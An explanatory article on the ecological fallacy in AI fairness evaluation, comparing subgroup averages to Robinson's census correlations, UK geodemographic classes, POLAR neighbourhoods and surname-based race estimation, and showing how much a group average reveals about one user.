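# The ecological fallacy in AI fairness evaluation: what subgroup averages say about individual users, and how to report the spread within groups

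## The ecological fallacy and the subgroup averages in AI evaluations

The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring something about individuals from a statistic that describes only the groups they belong to. The name comes from sociology, where "ecology" once meant the study of areas and the people living in them. The error first drew attention in research that compared regions, counties and city districts.

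Fairness evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI) systems typically give one average score for each demographic subgroup, such as older women or speakers of a regional dialect. Readers can easily make the same mistake with these scores by treating the average as a description of each person in the subgroup.

### Disaggregated evaluation

Evaluators report scores by subgroup because a system can score well overall while failing a whole group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a test set with 90 items from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A item right and every B item wrong has an overall accuracy of 90%, but its accuracy for group B is zero. Testing an AI system and reporting its results separately for each subgroup is called disaggregated evaluation. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly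 requires separate reporting of clinical trial results by race, gender and age. In AI, the method has uncovered serious failures. The paper cites, among other results, a test in which five commercial speech-recognition systems made far more errors for Black speakers than for white ones.

In an invented example, a company tests a dictation system on ten people, five from each of two groups, who all read the same passage aloud. The company computes each person's word error rate, which is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken. It publishes only the average for each group, 10% for group A and 20% for group B. Either version of group B below would produce that report.

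| | Word error rate of each person (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 10 |
| Group B, version 1 | 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 | 20 |
| Group B, version 2 | 7, 8, 10, 11, 64 | 20 |

In version 1, everyone in group B gets a noticeably worse transcript than anyone in group A. In version 2, four of the five people in group B get transcripts about as good as group A's, and the fifth gets one that is nearly useless. The ten-point gap is real in both versions, but they call for different fixes, and nobody can tell from the published numbers which one is true.

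Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, reviewed more than 400 studies of fairness in speech systems and found that the most common practice is to report one performance figure per demographic group. Some researchers then condense those figures into a single measure of disparity, such as the largest difference between any two groups. A few of these measures have names like "variance-based disparity", which a newcomer could mistake for a measure of how much individuals differ. They compare only group averages, so they give the same result for both versions of group B.

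Statisticians who work on these evaluations are explicit that the average is what they are after. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, divide the test material into domains, which may be task types, product lines or segments of users. For domain $i$ they want to know

$$\theta_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j} y_{ij},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of units in the domain and $y_{ij}$ is the grade the system earned on unit $j$, for instance one benchmark question or one customer-support conversation. The formula has no index for the person a unit came from. Their aim is to get accurate averages out of few graded units, and for that purpose it doesn't need one. The trouble starts when a reader wants to know about people.

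### Robinson's census study

In 1950 the sociologist Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, took on a habit of the social research of the time. Scholars of voting, delinquency and birth rates wanted to know how individuals behaved, but often had figures only for areas. So they correlated one percentage with another across areas and drew conclusions about people. The 1930 US census allowed a check on this, because it had the counts for individuals as well. Robinson computed the same correlations at several levels, for the population aged ten and over. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.)

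| | Across nine regions | Across states | Across persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | .946 | .773 | .203 |
| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | −.619 | −.526 | .118 |

For race, the regional figure is more than four times the individual one. For foreign birth even the sign is wrong. Regions with many immigrants had less illiteracy, yet immigrants themselves were illiterate more often than people born in the country, at about 10% against 3%. They had tended to settle where the native population read well. (A correction published in 2011 moved the state figure for foreign birth from −.526 to −.46, which is still negative.)

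The same census can give such different answers because a region's totals for race and literacy don't determine how many people of each race were illiterate. New England, one of the nine regions, had 6,702,000 people aged ten or over, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. These totals are the margins of a two-by-two table of race by literacy, and they are consistent with any number of illiterate Black residents from none to all 76,000. From the margins alone, the Black illiteracy rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The white rate could only be between about 2.5% and 3.7%, because the white population was so much larger. In fact, 4,000 Black residents were illiterate, a rate of about 5%.

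The correlation across regions depends only on nine pairs of margins. Many sets of cells fit the same margins, and the correlation across persons depends on the cells, so any one correlation across regions is compatible with many correlations across persons.

Robinson also stated the exact relation between the two:

$$r_e = k_1 r - k_2 r_w, \qquad k_1=\frac{1}{\eta_{XA}\,\eta_{YA}}, \qquad k_2=\frac{\sqrt{1-\eta_{XA}^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_{YA}^2}}{\eta_{XA}\,\eta_{YA}}.$$

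Here $r_e$ is the ecological correlation, computed from the area percentages, with each area weighted by its population. The individual correlation $r$ covers all persons, regardless of area. The within-area correlation $r_w$ is the population-weighted average of the individual correlations inside each area. The values $\eta_{XA}$ and $\eta_{YA}$ measure how strongly each trait clusters by area. Each is 0 if the trait is equally common everywhere and 1 if the people in each area either all have it or all lack it, and its square is the share of the trait's variance that lies between areas.

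The formula is easier to follow the other way round:

$$r = \eta_{XA}\,\eta_{YA}\,r_e + \sqrt{1-\eta_{XA}^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_{YA}^2}\;r_w.$$

The individual correlation $r$ combines the correlation between areas (the ecological correlation, $r_e$) with the correlation within them. When the traits cluster only weakly by area, the between-area part gets a small weight, so $r_e$ can be large even when $r$ is small. The same $r$ can also occur with very different values of $r_e$. As an invented example, suppose the clustering values are .5 and .2 and the individual correlation is .20. The ecological correlation is then about .90 if the within-area correlation is .13, about .30 if it is .20, and about −.12 if it is .25. Someone who has only area percentages cannot determine the within-area correlation.

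The ecological and individual correlations can be equal only if the within-area correlation is at least as large as the correlation for the whole population. Robinson thought this rarely happens, because people within an area are more alike than people in the country at large. The formula also explains why the ecological correlation is higher for regions than for states. Merging states into regions weakens the clustering, which raises the ecological correlation. It also raises the within-area correlation, which lowers the ecological correlation, but by less. Robinson concluded that ecological correlations cannot stand in for individual ones.

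Most later accounts concentrate on the area correlations. For AI evaluation the more useful part of the paper may be its plain table of individuals, because that table looks much more like a fairness report. In thousands of people, it reads:

| | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiterate | 1,512 | 2,406 | 3,918 |
| Literate | 7,780 | 85,574 | 93,354 |
| Total | 9,292 | 87,980 | 97,272 |

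About 16% of Black people and 3% of white people were illiterate, a sixfold difference, yet the correlation for the same table is only .203. Both figures are correct, but the first compares group rates and the second measures how closely race and illiteracy were associated across individuals. Guessing that a Black person was illiterate would have been wrong about 84% of the time. Illiteracy was also a poor guide to race, since about 61% of illiterate people were white because the white population was more than nine times as large.

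The gap is still just as important. A sixfold difference in illiteracy is strong evidence of unequal schooling, however much Black Americans differed from one another. A literacy campaign aimed only at Black people would have missed most of those who could not read, but one that ignored race would have overlooked the group in which illiteracy was most common.

### Two errors under one name

Robinson never used the phrase "ecological fallacy". In a passage that appears in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), Hubert and Wainer credit the label to Selvin, who used it in 1958, and trace the idea to a 1939 article by E. L. Thorndike. Writers have since applied the label to two different mistakes.

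One is the mistake Robinson attacked, which is to assume that an association between two group-level variables equals the association between the same variables in individuals. *What can ecological studies tell us about death?*, a commentary on epidemiological methods, uses the term this way. The problem still arises in political science. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, illustrate it with the 1968 presidential campaign of George Wallace, a segregationist. Counties with more Black residents gave Wallace fewer votes in South Carolina but more in North Carolina. The North Carolina pattern came from white voters, whose support for Wallace was higher in counties with more Black residents. In a survey at the time, 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. An analyst who assumed that the county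 pattern held for individuals would wrongly conclude that Black voters in North Carolina favoured a candidate who ran against civil rights.

Kuriwaki and McCartan treat this as a missing data problem. For each county, the analyst knows the total Wallace vote and wants to know two rates, one among Black voters and one among everyone else. Estimating them requires an assumption, such as that white voters behave alike wherever they live, which failed in North Carolina. More than twenty sets of researchers have proposed methods or adjustments since 1997. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested established and new methods on election data for which the true answers were known. All of the methods tended to overestimate how far voting split along racial lines and underestimate how many people voted for different parties for different offices.

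The other, simpler mistake is to assume that a member's value equals the group's mean, which logicians call the fallacy of division. In the dictation example, someone makes this mistake if they see the 20% for group B and tell a particular member to expect one wrong word in five. This mistake doesn't involve a second variable or a correlation across areas. The group's mean is correct, but an individual member's error rate may differ from it.

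In AI evaluations, the main risk is this second mistake. In an ordinary disaggregated evaluation, the tester knows the subgroup and the result for every item, so the cells of the table can be filled in directly, as in Robinson's table of individuals, rather than inferred from the margins. Robinson's own problem does arise when the groups are places. An analyst who knows only an image classifier's accuracy in each of fifty countries, and each country's average income, cannot conclude from a correlation between the two that poorer people within a country get worse results. Schemes that sort neighbourhoods into types and describe every resident by that type have a similar problem.

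The second mistake is easier to make with AI scores than with census rates. Robinson's table counts each person as either literate or illiterate, so a figure of 16% illiterate can only describe a population. But a single speaker can have a word error rate of 20%, so a group average of 20% can be mistaken for an individual result even when it fits nobody in the group.

The social scientists Robinson criticised used area data because they had nothing better. AI evaluators usually have more detailed data. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) considers metrics that an evaluator computes case by case and then averages within each subgroup. This means the evaluator has, at some point, a file with one row per case. If the rows also identify the person, the evaluator can, with very little extra work,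 compute a person-level score, which is the average over all of that person's test items. Publishing only the subgroup average discards this information. Evaluators can't always avoid the loss, since some test sets have no such identifiers and others have only one item per person, but when the data allow person-level scores, leaving them out is a choice.

Subgroup averages can hide substantial differences between users in the same group. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) reports tests of recommender systems in which every user had a score. In one analysis of recommendations from the language model GLM-4-9B, the researchers grouped users in several ways, and unfairness was greater within groups than between them in every grouping. Barocas and colleagues write that "no group is a monolith" and advise evaluators to test across a range of values for any other factor that might affect performance.

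Pfohl and colleagues show that when populations differ, for example in how common a disease is, even the best possible model will generally score differently across subgroups. Equal averages are therefore an unreliable sign of fairness. Publishing every individual result would not solve this problem, because it concerns the comparison between groups.

### The converse error

Many researchers concluded from Robinson's 1950 paper that only individual data can be trusted, which is a broader lesson than the paper supports. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes this attitude in epidemiology as a belief that individual-level associations are inherently more truthful than ecological ones. The belief leads to the opposite error, the individualistic fallacy, in which researchers explain what happens to people by their own characteristics and ignore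 the setting they live in.

Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting Robinson*, showed the consequences of this error for Robinson's own subject matter. They fitted a multilevel model, a regression that handles individuals and their states at the same time, to 1930 census data to predict the log odds of being illiterate. The predictors were race and nativity for individuals and, for states, whether Jim Crow laws segregated education. Illiteracy varied greatly between states, and the states' racial and immigrant make-up could not account for the variation. Once the model allowed for differences between states, the individual-level association between illiteracy and race or nativity became considerably weaker. States with segregated schooling had more illiteracy among both Black and white residents, and the effect was stronger for Black residents.

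In Harvard Medical School's account of the researchers' work, Subramanian calls Robinson's 1950 calculations "flawless" but faults his conclusion and how later readers interpreted it. In the same account, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh defends the narrower reading, that Robinson was warning against inferring individual relationships from aggregate ones.

The few regional tables that Robinson printed strongly suggest that place mattered. They cover New England, the Middle Atlantic states, the East North Central states and the Pacific coast, and about 4% of Black people in these four regions combined were illiterate. In the Middle Atlantic states, the Black and white rates were nearly equal, at 3.7% and 3.5%. In the other five regions, which include the whole of the South, the Black rate was about 19%, calculated by subtracting the four regions from the national totals. The national average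 of 16% was therefore far too high for the first group of regions and somewhat too low for the second. This comparison cannot by itself separate the effect of segregated schools from that of poverty, or from differences between those who moved north and those who stayed, but it makes it hard to treat the 16% as a trait of Black Americans regardless of where they lived.

Fairness evaluators can make the same error with person-level scores. Barocas and colleagues point out that poor lighting degrades face detection more for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin. Suppose an evaluator publishes a score for every person but does not record the lighting. Readers will learn who got bad results, but they may well attribute those results to the people themselves, even though better lighting would have improved them.

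## Geodemographic classes: how they are built, criticised and defended

A geodemographic classification sorts small areas into types by the characteristics of their residents, then describes residents by their area's type. Researchers developed the method in the 1970s to direct deprivation relief money within Liverpool (Singleton 2014, *Cities and Context*). Companies adopted it in the 1980s, when they noticed that consumption of certain products varied with the type of area, and public bodies now use it in health, education and policing. Its users and critics have long argued about how much a type of area reveals about someone who lives there, and readers of subgroup averages face much the same question.

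### From census tables to a label

In *Creating the 2011 Area Classification for Output Areas (2011 OAC)*, Gale, Singleton and colleagues describe every step of building one geodemographic classification, and they released their code. They classified output areas, the smallest areas for which the UK census publishes detailed results, each with about 300 people.

They started from 167 census variables on age, household make-up, housing, health, education and work. They dropped 86, kept 41 and merged the other 40 into 19 composites, which left 60. This was necessary because overlapping variables give hidden extra weight to what they measure. Three variables that track marriage, for example, would count marriage three times. Nearly all of the 60 are percentages, such as the share of households that rent from a private landlord.

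Many of these percentages are low in most areas and very high in a few. To reduce the pull of the extremes, the team replaced each value $x$ with $\log(x+\sqrt{x^2+1})$, which compresses large values. They then put every variable on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$z = \frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}.$$

Each output area was now a point with 60 coordinates, and an algorithm called k-means could group the points that lay close together. It starts with $k$ randomly placed centres and assigns each area to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its areas, assigns the areas again, and repeats until no area changes class. The aim is to make the following sum small:

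$$W=\sum_{c=1}^{k}\;\sum_{i \in c}\lVert z_i-m_c\rVert^2,$$

where $z_i$ is the position of area $i$ and $m_c$ is the centre of class $c$. Different random starts lead to different classes, so the team ran the algorithm 10,000 times and kept the run with the lowest $W$. They compared 27 ways of preparing the data and between five and nine classes, and settled on eight "supergroups". Splitting these in the same way gave 26 groups and then 76 subgroups.

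The team named the classes last, using the characteristics of each class's centre. The supergroups include Rural Residents, Suburbanites and Hard-Pressed Living. The team avoided words that might sound pejorative, though the lower levels still include Challenged Asian Terraces and Indian Tech Achievers. They also acknowledged that combining variables in this way risks the ecological fallacy.

A company or council classifies a person by looking up their postcode, finding the output area it belongs to and reading off that area's class. Businesses use such classes to decide which consumers to target and even to judge creditworthiness, according to *Extending Geodemographics Using Data Primitives* (Gray, Buckner and Comber, 2021). The current edition, GeoDS's *Output Area Classification (2021/2)* (2025), has eight supergroups, 21 groups and 52 subgroups. The national statistics office, ONS, applies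 the same method to the UK's 374 local authority districts, and warns that the class names are based on average characteristics and fit some districts better than others.

A resident is two averages away from the label. The census first turns households into percentages for an area, and the clustering then turns areas into a centre for a class. For any one characteristic, the variance across people splits accordingly:

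$$\sigma^2_{\text{people}}=\sigma^2_{\text{within areas}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between areas of one class}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between classes}}.$$

Better clustering moves variance from between areas in the same class to between classes, but it doesn't change the variance within areas. If 40% of an area's households rent, the algorithm receives that percentage but not which households rent. The variance within areas can be large. In data from a UK census rehearsal that recorded income, location accounted for only a small fraction of the variation in incomes.

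### How boundaries change the result

The classes also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the residents. Singleton applied the data and method of the 2011 national scheme to Liverpool alone. The city's areas fell into different classes because the algorithm compared them with one another instead of with the whole country.

Statistics for areas also change when someone redraws the boundaries, even if the residents stay the same. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. An invented town of four neighbourhoods, each with 100 young people, illustrates it. In the two northern neighbourhoods 10% go to university, and in the two southern ones 50% do. If the council divides the town into a northern and a southern ward, the rates are 10% and 50%. If it divides the town into an eastern and a western ward, both rates are 30%. A programme for wards with rates below 20% would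 reach 200 young people under the first map and nobody under the second.

This example changes only the shape of the wards, but their size also has an effect. Merging all four neighbourhoods also gives 30%, and merging areas can change a correlation, as it did when Robinson moved from states to regions.

How much harm this does in practice is disputed. Richard Webber, who built several of the early classifications, is quoted by Singleton as saying he had "yet to come across any real world example" of a conclusion made invalid by the problem. That may be fair for broad national patterns, but it is less reassuring when money depends on which side of a boundary someone lives on, as it did in English higher education.

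### Diversity inside the classes

Voas and Williamson (2001), in *The diversity of diversity*, tested two classification systems against variables from the 1991 census. They examined England and Wales by district, ward and enumeration district, then the smallest census area. They also looked at how strongly the variables were correlated, how much of the variation a few underlying components could explain, and which kinds of area were least typical.

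They found that small areas differ from one another in many separate ways, so a few dimensions cannot describe an area fully. On most scales, diversity remained after classification. They concluded that a classification built for a particular task has advantages over a general one. A health service looking for areas with many smokers would do better to sort areas by things related to smoking than to use classes that also reflect housing, car ownership and marriage.

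Later figures from Gale and colleagues support this. The average squared distance between an area and the centre of its class was 0.87 for the eight supergroups and 0.77 for the 76 subgroups, so using more than nine times as many classes reduced it by only about 11%. This is partly because a general-purpose scheme has to fit 60 variables at once, and areas with similar housing may differ in their residents' ages or occupations.

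Gray and colleagues add that few areas are typical of their class. The label doesn't show this, because an area near the centre of a class gets the same label as one halfway to another class. They discuss "soft" classifications, which give each area a degree of membership in several classes, but these are harder to use.

All of this evidence concerns differences between areas. It leaves out differences between people in the same area, so the residents of a class must be even more diverse than it shows.

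### Low participation neighbourhoods

In England, universities and government used area types to decide which young people to help. The Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE), which distributed public money to universities, ranked electoral wards by the proportion of young people who entered higher education by age 19. It then divided the wards into quintiles, each with a fifth of the young population. The scheme, called POLAR, is simpler than a full geodemographic classification because it sorts areas by a single variable. "Low participation neighbourhoods" usually meant the lowest two quintiles.

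Harrison and McCaig's 2015 paper *An ecological fallacy in higher education policy* examined these neighbourhoods and who lived in them. The neighbourhoods were wards, which are political units of very uneven size. In 2001 the smallest in England had 112 residents and the largest had 35,106. Many practitioners believed that POLAR was precise down to the postcode, which covers about 20 homes, because HEFCE had published a list of postcodes and their quintiles. The list gave every postcode its ward's quintile.

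Harrison and McCaig had individual data on university applicants aged 18 or 19 in 2008, including the occupation of the higher-paid parent. They called managerial, professional and intermediate occupations "higher" and the rest "lower". For applicants whose class and area were both known, the counts were:

| Social class | In low participation neighbourhoods | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
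| Higher | 30,514 | 116,750 | 147,264 |
| Lower | 25,973 | 45,893 | 71,866 |
| Total | 56,487 | 162,643 | 219,130 |

Of the applicants from low participation neighbourhoods, 54% came from the higher classes, while 64% of all lower-class applicants lived outside these neighbourhoods. A university that gave bursaries to every applicant from these neighbourhoods, and to nobody else, would have given them to more higher-class than lower-class applicants and missed nearly two-thirds of the lower-class applicants.

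The table still shows a weak association between class and neighbourhood. Some 36% of lower-class applicants lived in low participation neighbourhoods, against 21% of higher-class applicants. Harrison and McCaig play this down. They note that about 60% of young people live outside these neighbourhoods, so the 64% of lower-class applicants who did is only slightly above what chance would produce. The right comparison is with all the applicants in the table, 26% of whom lived in low participation neighbourhoods. If class and neighbourhood were unrelated, the share among lower-class applicants would also have been 26%, not 36%. Across individuals, the correlation between class and type of neighbourhood is about .17.

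Applicants are a selected group because higher-class teenagers are more likely to apply, so Harrison and McCaig also estimated the class of all 17-year-olds. They found that 44% of those from lower classes lived in low participation neighbourhoods, compared with about 29% of those from higher classes. Lower-class teenagers outnumbered higher-class ones in these neighbourhoods by about two to one. These estimates are less solid than the applicant figures because nobody had recorded the class of each 17-year-old. Harrison and McCaig had to assume that 17-year-olds were distributed across classes in the same way as families with children in the same ward.

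Universities received an extra £356 for each full-time undergraduate from the lowest quintile and £178 for each from the next, whatever the student's own circumstances. More than a third of universities used area data when deciding who qualified for awards under a national scholarship scheme. The University of Nottingham was puzzled when its intake from low participation neighbourhoods fell in 2009 while its intake from low-income backgrounds rose significantly. This is less puzzling if the two groups overlap only partly. In its guidance for the scholarships, HEFCE itself warned that POLAR was "not suited to making decisions based upon individuals".

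### The funding council's reply

Critics had also complained that wards were too large and could hide pockets of high or low participation. HEFCE's *Further information on POLAR3* (2014) tested this by calculating participation rates for the output areas inside each ward and assigning each output area to a quintile. It classed an output area as substantially different if it was two or more quintiles from its ward.

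Output areas contain few young people, so their rates would vary by chance even in a uniform ward. The analysts simulated this chance variation and subtracted it from the variation they observed. The figures are percentages of young people living in substantially different output areas.

| Ward's quintile | Observed | Expected by chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest participation) | 14.3 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
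| 2 | 20.7 | 11.0 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 46.2 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| 5 (highest participation) | 17.7 | 7.2 | 10.5 |

In the lowest quintile, about one young person in 14 lived in an output area with a substantially different rate. The result was similar in London and in the countryside, where critics had expected wards to be most mixed. HEFCE found that smaller units would capture more of the local variation, but their rates would be more prone to random error. These findings are a good defence of the narrow claim that wards were a reasonable unit for measuring participation.

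The test is lenient because it ignores differences between adjacent quintiles, including the difference between quintiles 2 and 3. Low participation neighbourhoods usually comprise quintiles 1 and 2, so an output area in quintile 3 would not qualify on its own, but does if its ward is in quintile 2. About one in eight young people in the middle quintile lived in output areas with participation low enough for quintile 1, and a university relying on POLAR would not have found them.

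A more basic problem is that the study compares areas with smaller areas, whereas Harrison and McCaig's objection is about individual people. Suppose half of a country's young people live in wards where 15% go to university, the other half live in wards where 45% do, and every street has the same rate as its ward. These wards would pass HEFCE's test perfectly, but the difference between the two kinds of ward would account for only about 11% of the variance in who goes to university. The other 89% would be between people in the same kind of ward.

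The evidence is against one possible defence, that everyone in a ward where 15% enter higher education has the same 15% chance of entering, with luck deciding who does. Martin (2025), in *Investigating the relationship between higher education participation, personal characteristics and area of residence*, followed everyone at English state schools who took the national exams at 16 in 2015. By age 19, 23.4% of those eligible for free school meals had entered higher education, against 41.3% of the others. Exam results accounted for much of the difference, so two neighbours with different results do not have the same chance of entering.

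Martin's data also give a reason not to dismiss place. After he controlled for exam results and other characteristics, young people from the highest POLAR quintile were still 5.2 percentage points more likely to enter higher education than those from the lowest. Local schools, transport, expectations or family circumstances missing from the records might explain the remaining gap.

HEFCE's analysts advised against using POLAR as a substitute for other measures of disadvantage. They found that 34% of children in the lowest-participation wards were income-deprived, against 11% in the highest, but that London did not follow this pattern. In HEFCE's accompanying press release, *POLAR3*, a director of the council called POLAR an "appropriate and reliable tool" for practitioners seeking to "better understand and identify young people" likely to benefit from outreach, although the study had tested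 only whether POLAR identified areas.

### What the classes are good for

The better argument for area classes is that many decisions are about areas. An outreach team, for example, has to choose where to hold its events. Among the 2008 applicants, 46% of those in low participation neighbourhoods were from lower classes, against 28% elsewhere, so a team that met 100 applicants in each kind of place could expect to meet 18 more lower-class applicants in the low participation neighbourhoods. That gain is worthwhile, since the lookup table is free.

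Brunsdon, Longley and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting participation in higher education*, measured how much full geodemographic classes improve prediction. For each output area, their model multiplies the number of 18- and 19-year-olds by the average rate for the area's class to predict how many are in full-time higher education. They fitted it to 90% of output areas and tested it on the rest. When they used the national rate everywhere, the prediction was wrong by an average of 0.678 students per area. With seven classes the error fell to 0.626, and with 52 classes to 0.612.

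The 10% reduction understates what the classes achieve, because an output area has only a few residents of that age, and even someone who knew each area's true rate would often get the count wrong. Most of the improvement came from the first seven classes. Census variables used directly performed about as well, though Brunsdon and colleagues argue that this depends on choosing the right ones. They tested predictions of counts for areas, so their results don't support predicting whether a particular 18-year-old will go to university.

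### Race inferred from surname and neighbourhood

Area averages also enter AI audits directly. An American lender or tax authority often has no record of a person's race, and an auditor who wants to compare racial groups must estimate it. A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname and that of a neighbourhood. For race $r$, surname $s$ and neighbourhood $g$,

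$$P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{P(r\mid s)\,P(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid s)\,P(g\mid r')}.$$

$P(r\mid s)$ is the share of people with the surname who belong to race $r$, and $P(g\mid r)$ is the share of all people of race $r$ who live in the neighbourhood. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated.

As an invented example with only two races, suppose 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2/1.8, or about 67%.

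An auditor can use such probabilities in several ways. For a thresholded estimate, the auditor assigns a race to each person whose probability is high enough, then compares the groups. A weighted estimate keeps everyone in both groups, so this applicant would count as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one. The auditor can also fit a straight line relating the outcome to the probability of being Black and take its slope as the gap.

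These estimates can differ widely. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two neighbourhoods, X and Y, and that surnames add no information. X is 80% Black and Y is 20% Black. The lender refuses 26% of applicants in X and 14% in Y. Both versions below fit those figures.

| | Refused in X: Black, white | Refused in Y: Black, white | True racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 30%, 10% | 30%, 10% | 20 points |
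| Version 2 | 26%, 26% | 14%, 14% | 7.2 points |

In version 1 the lender treats Black applicants worse wherever they live. In version 2 it treats everyone in X worse, and Black applicants suffer more because more of them live there. The auditor, who does not know anyone's race, sees the same data in both versions and gets the same three estimates: 7.2 points from weighting, 12 from a threshold of 50%, and 20 from the line. The true gap is 20 points in version 1, where only the line is right, and 7.2 points in version 2, where only weighting is right.

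Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out where such errors come from. If $Y$ is the outcome, $B$ is 1 for Black people and 0 for others, $b$ is the estimated probability that $B=1$, and $p$ is the overall share of Black people, then for accurate probabilities

$$\text{true gap}-\text{weighted gap}=\frac{E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y,B\mid b)]}{p(1-p)}.$$

The numerator is the association between race and outcome among people with the same estimated probability. Weighting misses this association entirely, for the same reason that Robinson's area correlations missed what happened inside each area. Chen and colleagues used location as a proxy for race in mortgage data and found that thresholded estimates generally exaggerated the gap, while weighted estimates tended to understate it. The size of the exaggeration depended heavily on the threshold.

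One response is to publish the full range of gaps that are consistent with the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou showed how to calculate this range in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. In the lending example, with no further assumptions, the gap could be anything from 28 points against white applicants to 40 points against Black applicants.

Elzayn and colleagues, in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, obtained a much narrower range by adding two assumptions. They assumed that Black taxpayers are audited at least as often as others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and that, within each race, audits do not become rarer as that probability rises. Under these assumptions, the weighted estimate is a lower limit and the slope of the line is an upper limit, as in the lending example. They concluded that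 the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Even the lower figure is a large disparity, although the researchers could not be certain which taxpayers were Black.

Many audits still use a single estimate. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which published its version of BISG in 2014, used the probabilities to look for disparities in lending. Errors about individuals are tolerable for that purpose if they do not distort the comparison between groups, but the same probability would be a poor basis for deciding whom to compensate.

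### AI subgroups compared with area classes

Telling a 70-year-old to expect the average word error rate of speakers over 65 is much like awarding a bursary by postcode. The choice of boundaries also matters in both cases. An evaluator who moves the cut-off from 65 to 60, or merges people in their sixties with people in their nineties, can change the measured gap between age groups without making any new recordings.

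The comparison is weaker on how alike the members of a group should be. K-means groups areas to be as similar as possible on the variables supplied to it, yet a good deal of diversity remains within each class. Evaluators don't group speakers by age or sex to make their error rates similar, so there is even less reason to assume that they are. However, a dialect group may share exactly the sounds that a speech system gets wrong, and its members' scores could then be more alike than the incomes of residents in any area class. The similarity of scores within a group therefore has to be measured on the system in question.

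AI evaluators are usually better placed to make those measurements because they can often score each speaker directly. Harrison and McCaig needed a separate source on parents' occupations before they could check what the neighbourhood types concealed. The evaluators' advantage is smaller with BISG, because they may know a speaker's score but be uncertain of the speaker's group.

Geodemographic classes also differ from legally protected groups in why they matter. The Suburbanites class exists because a clustering algorithm put a centre in a particular place, and a different run or set of variables could dissolve it. The law protects people from discrimination by race, sex and disability, and there is a history of unequal treatment on each of these grounds, so a gap between such groups matters however much their members differ.

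## What a group average implies about one member

Suppose a company knows exactly how well its AI system serves each user and gives each one a true score, where higher is better. The users fall into two groups of equal size, with an average score of 100 in group A and 94 in group B. In both groups the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 12, so about two-thirds of members are within 12 points of their group's average. A real evaluator has only estimates of these scores, and errors in the estimates make users look more different from one another than they are. With true scores, we can calculate what the two averages imply about one user.

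### The between-group share

The law of total variance splits the variance of the scores across all users into a part between groups and a part within them:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y\mid G]\big)+E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid G)\big].$$

Here $Y$ is a user's score and $G$ is the user's group. $\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid G])$ is the variance of the group averages around the overall average, and $E[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid G)]$ is the average variance inside the groups. The between-group share is the fraction of all the variance that is due to differences between the group averages:

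$$\text{between-group share}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid G])}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

In the example, the overall average is 97 and each group's average is 3 points away from it, so the variance between groups is 3² = 9. The variance within groups is 12² = 144. The between-group share of the total variance is therefore 9/153, or about 6%, and the other 94% is between people in the same group.

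This share is also the correlation between the scores of two people picked at random from the same group, as Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) explain in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*. If it were 100%, every member's score would equal the group's average. They note that when researchers group people by neighbourhood, school or workplace, the share is often below 5% and rarely above 10%, so the 6% in the example is not unusually low.

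When differences between groups account for only 6% of the variance in scores, knowing a user's group barely improves a prediction of that user's score. If the group is unknown, the best guess is 97, and about 95% of users score within 24.2 points of it. If the user is known to be in group B, the best guess is 94, and about 95% of the group score within 23.5 points of it. Knowing the group changes the guess by 3 points and narrows the range by only 3%, because the range is proportional to the standard deviation, which is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.059}\approx 0.97$. Even with a between-group share of 50%, the range would be 71% as wide as it is when the group is unknown.

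The averages alone don't determine the share. In the ten-person dictation test, where the groups had average word error rates of 10% and 20%, the share is 83% if everyone in group B got a poor transcript and 9% if one person got a terrible one.

### Two people picked at random

The bell curves for groups A and B cross at 97. About 40% of group A scores below that point and 40% of group B scores above it, so the curves share about 80% of their area. The best guess of a user's group from their score is A above 97 and B below it, which would be right 60% of the time. About 31% of group B's members score above group A's average.

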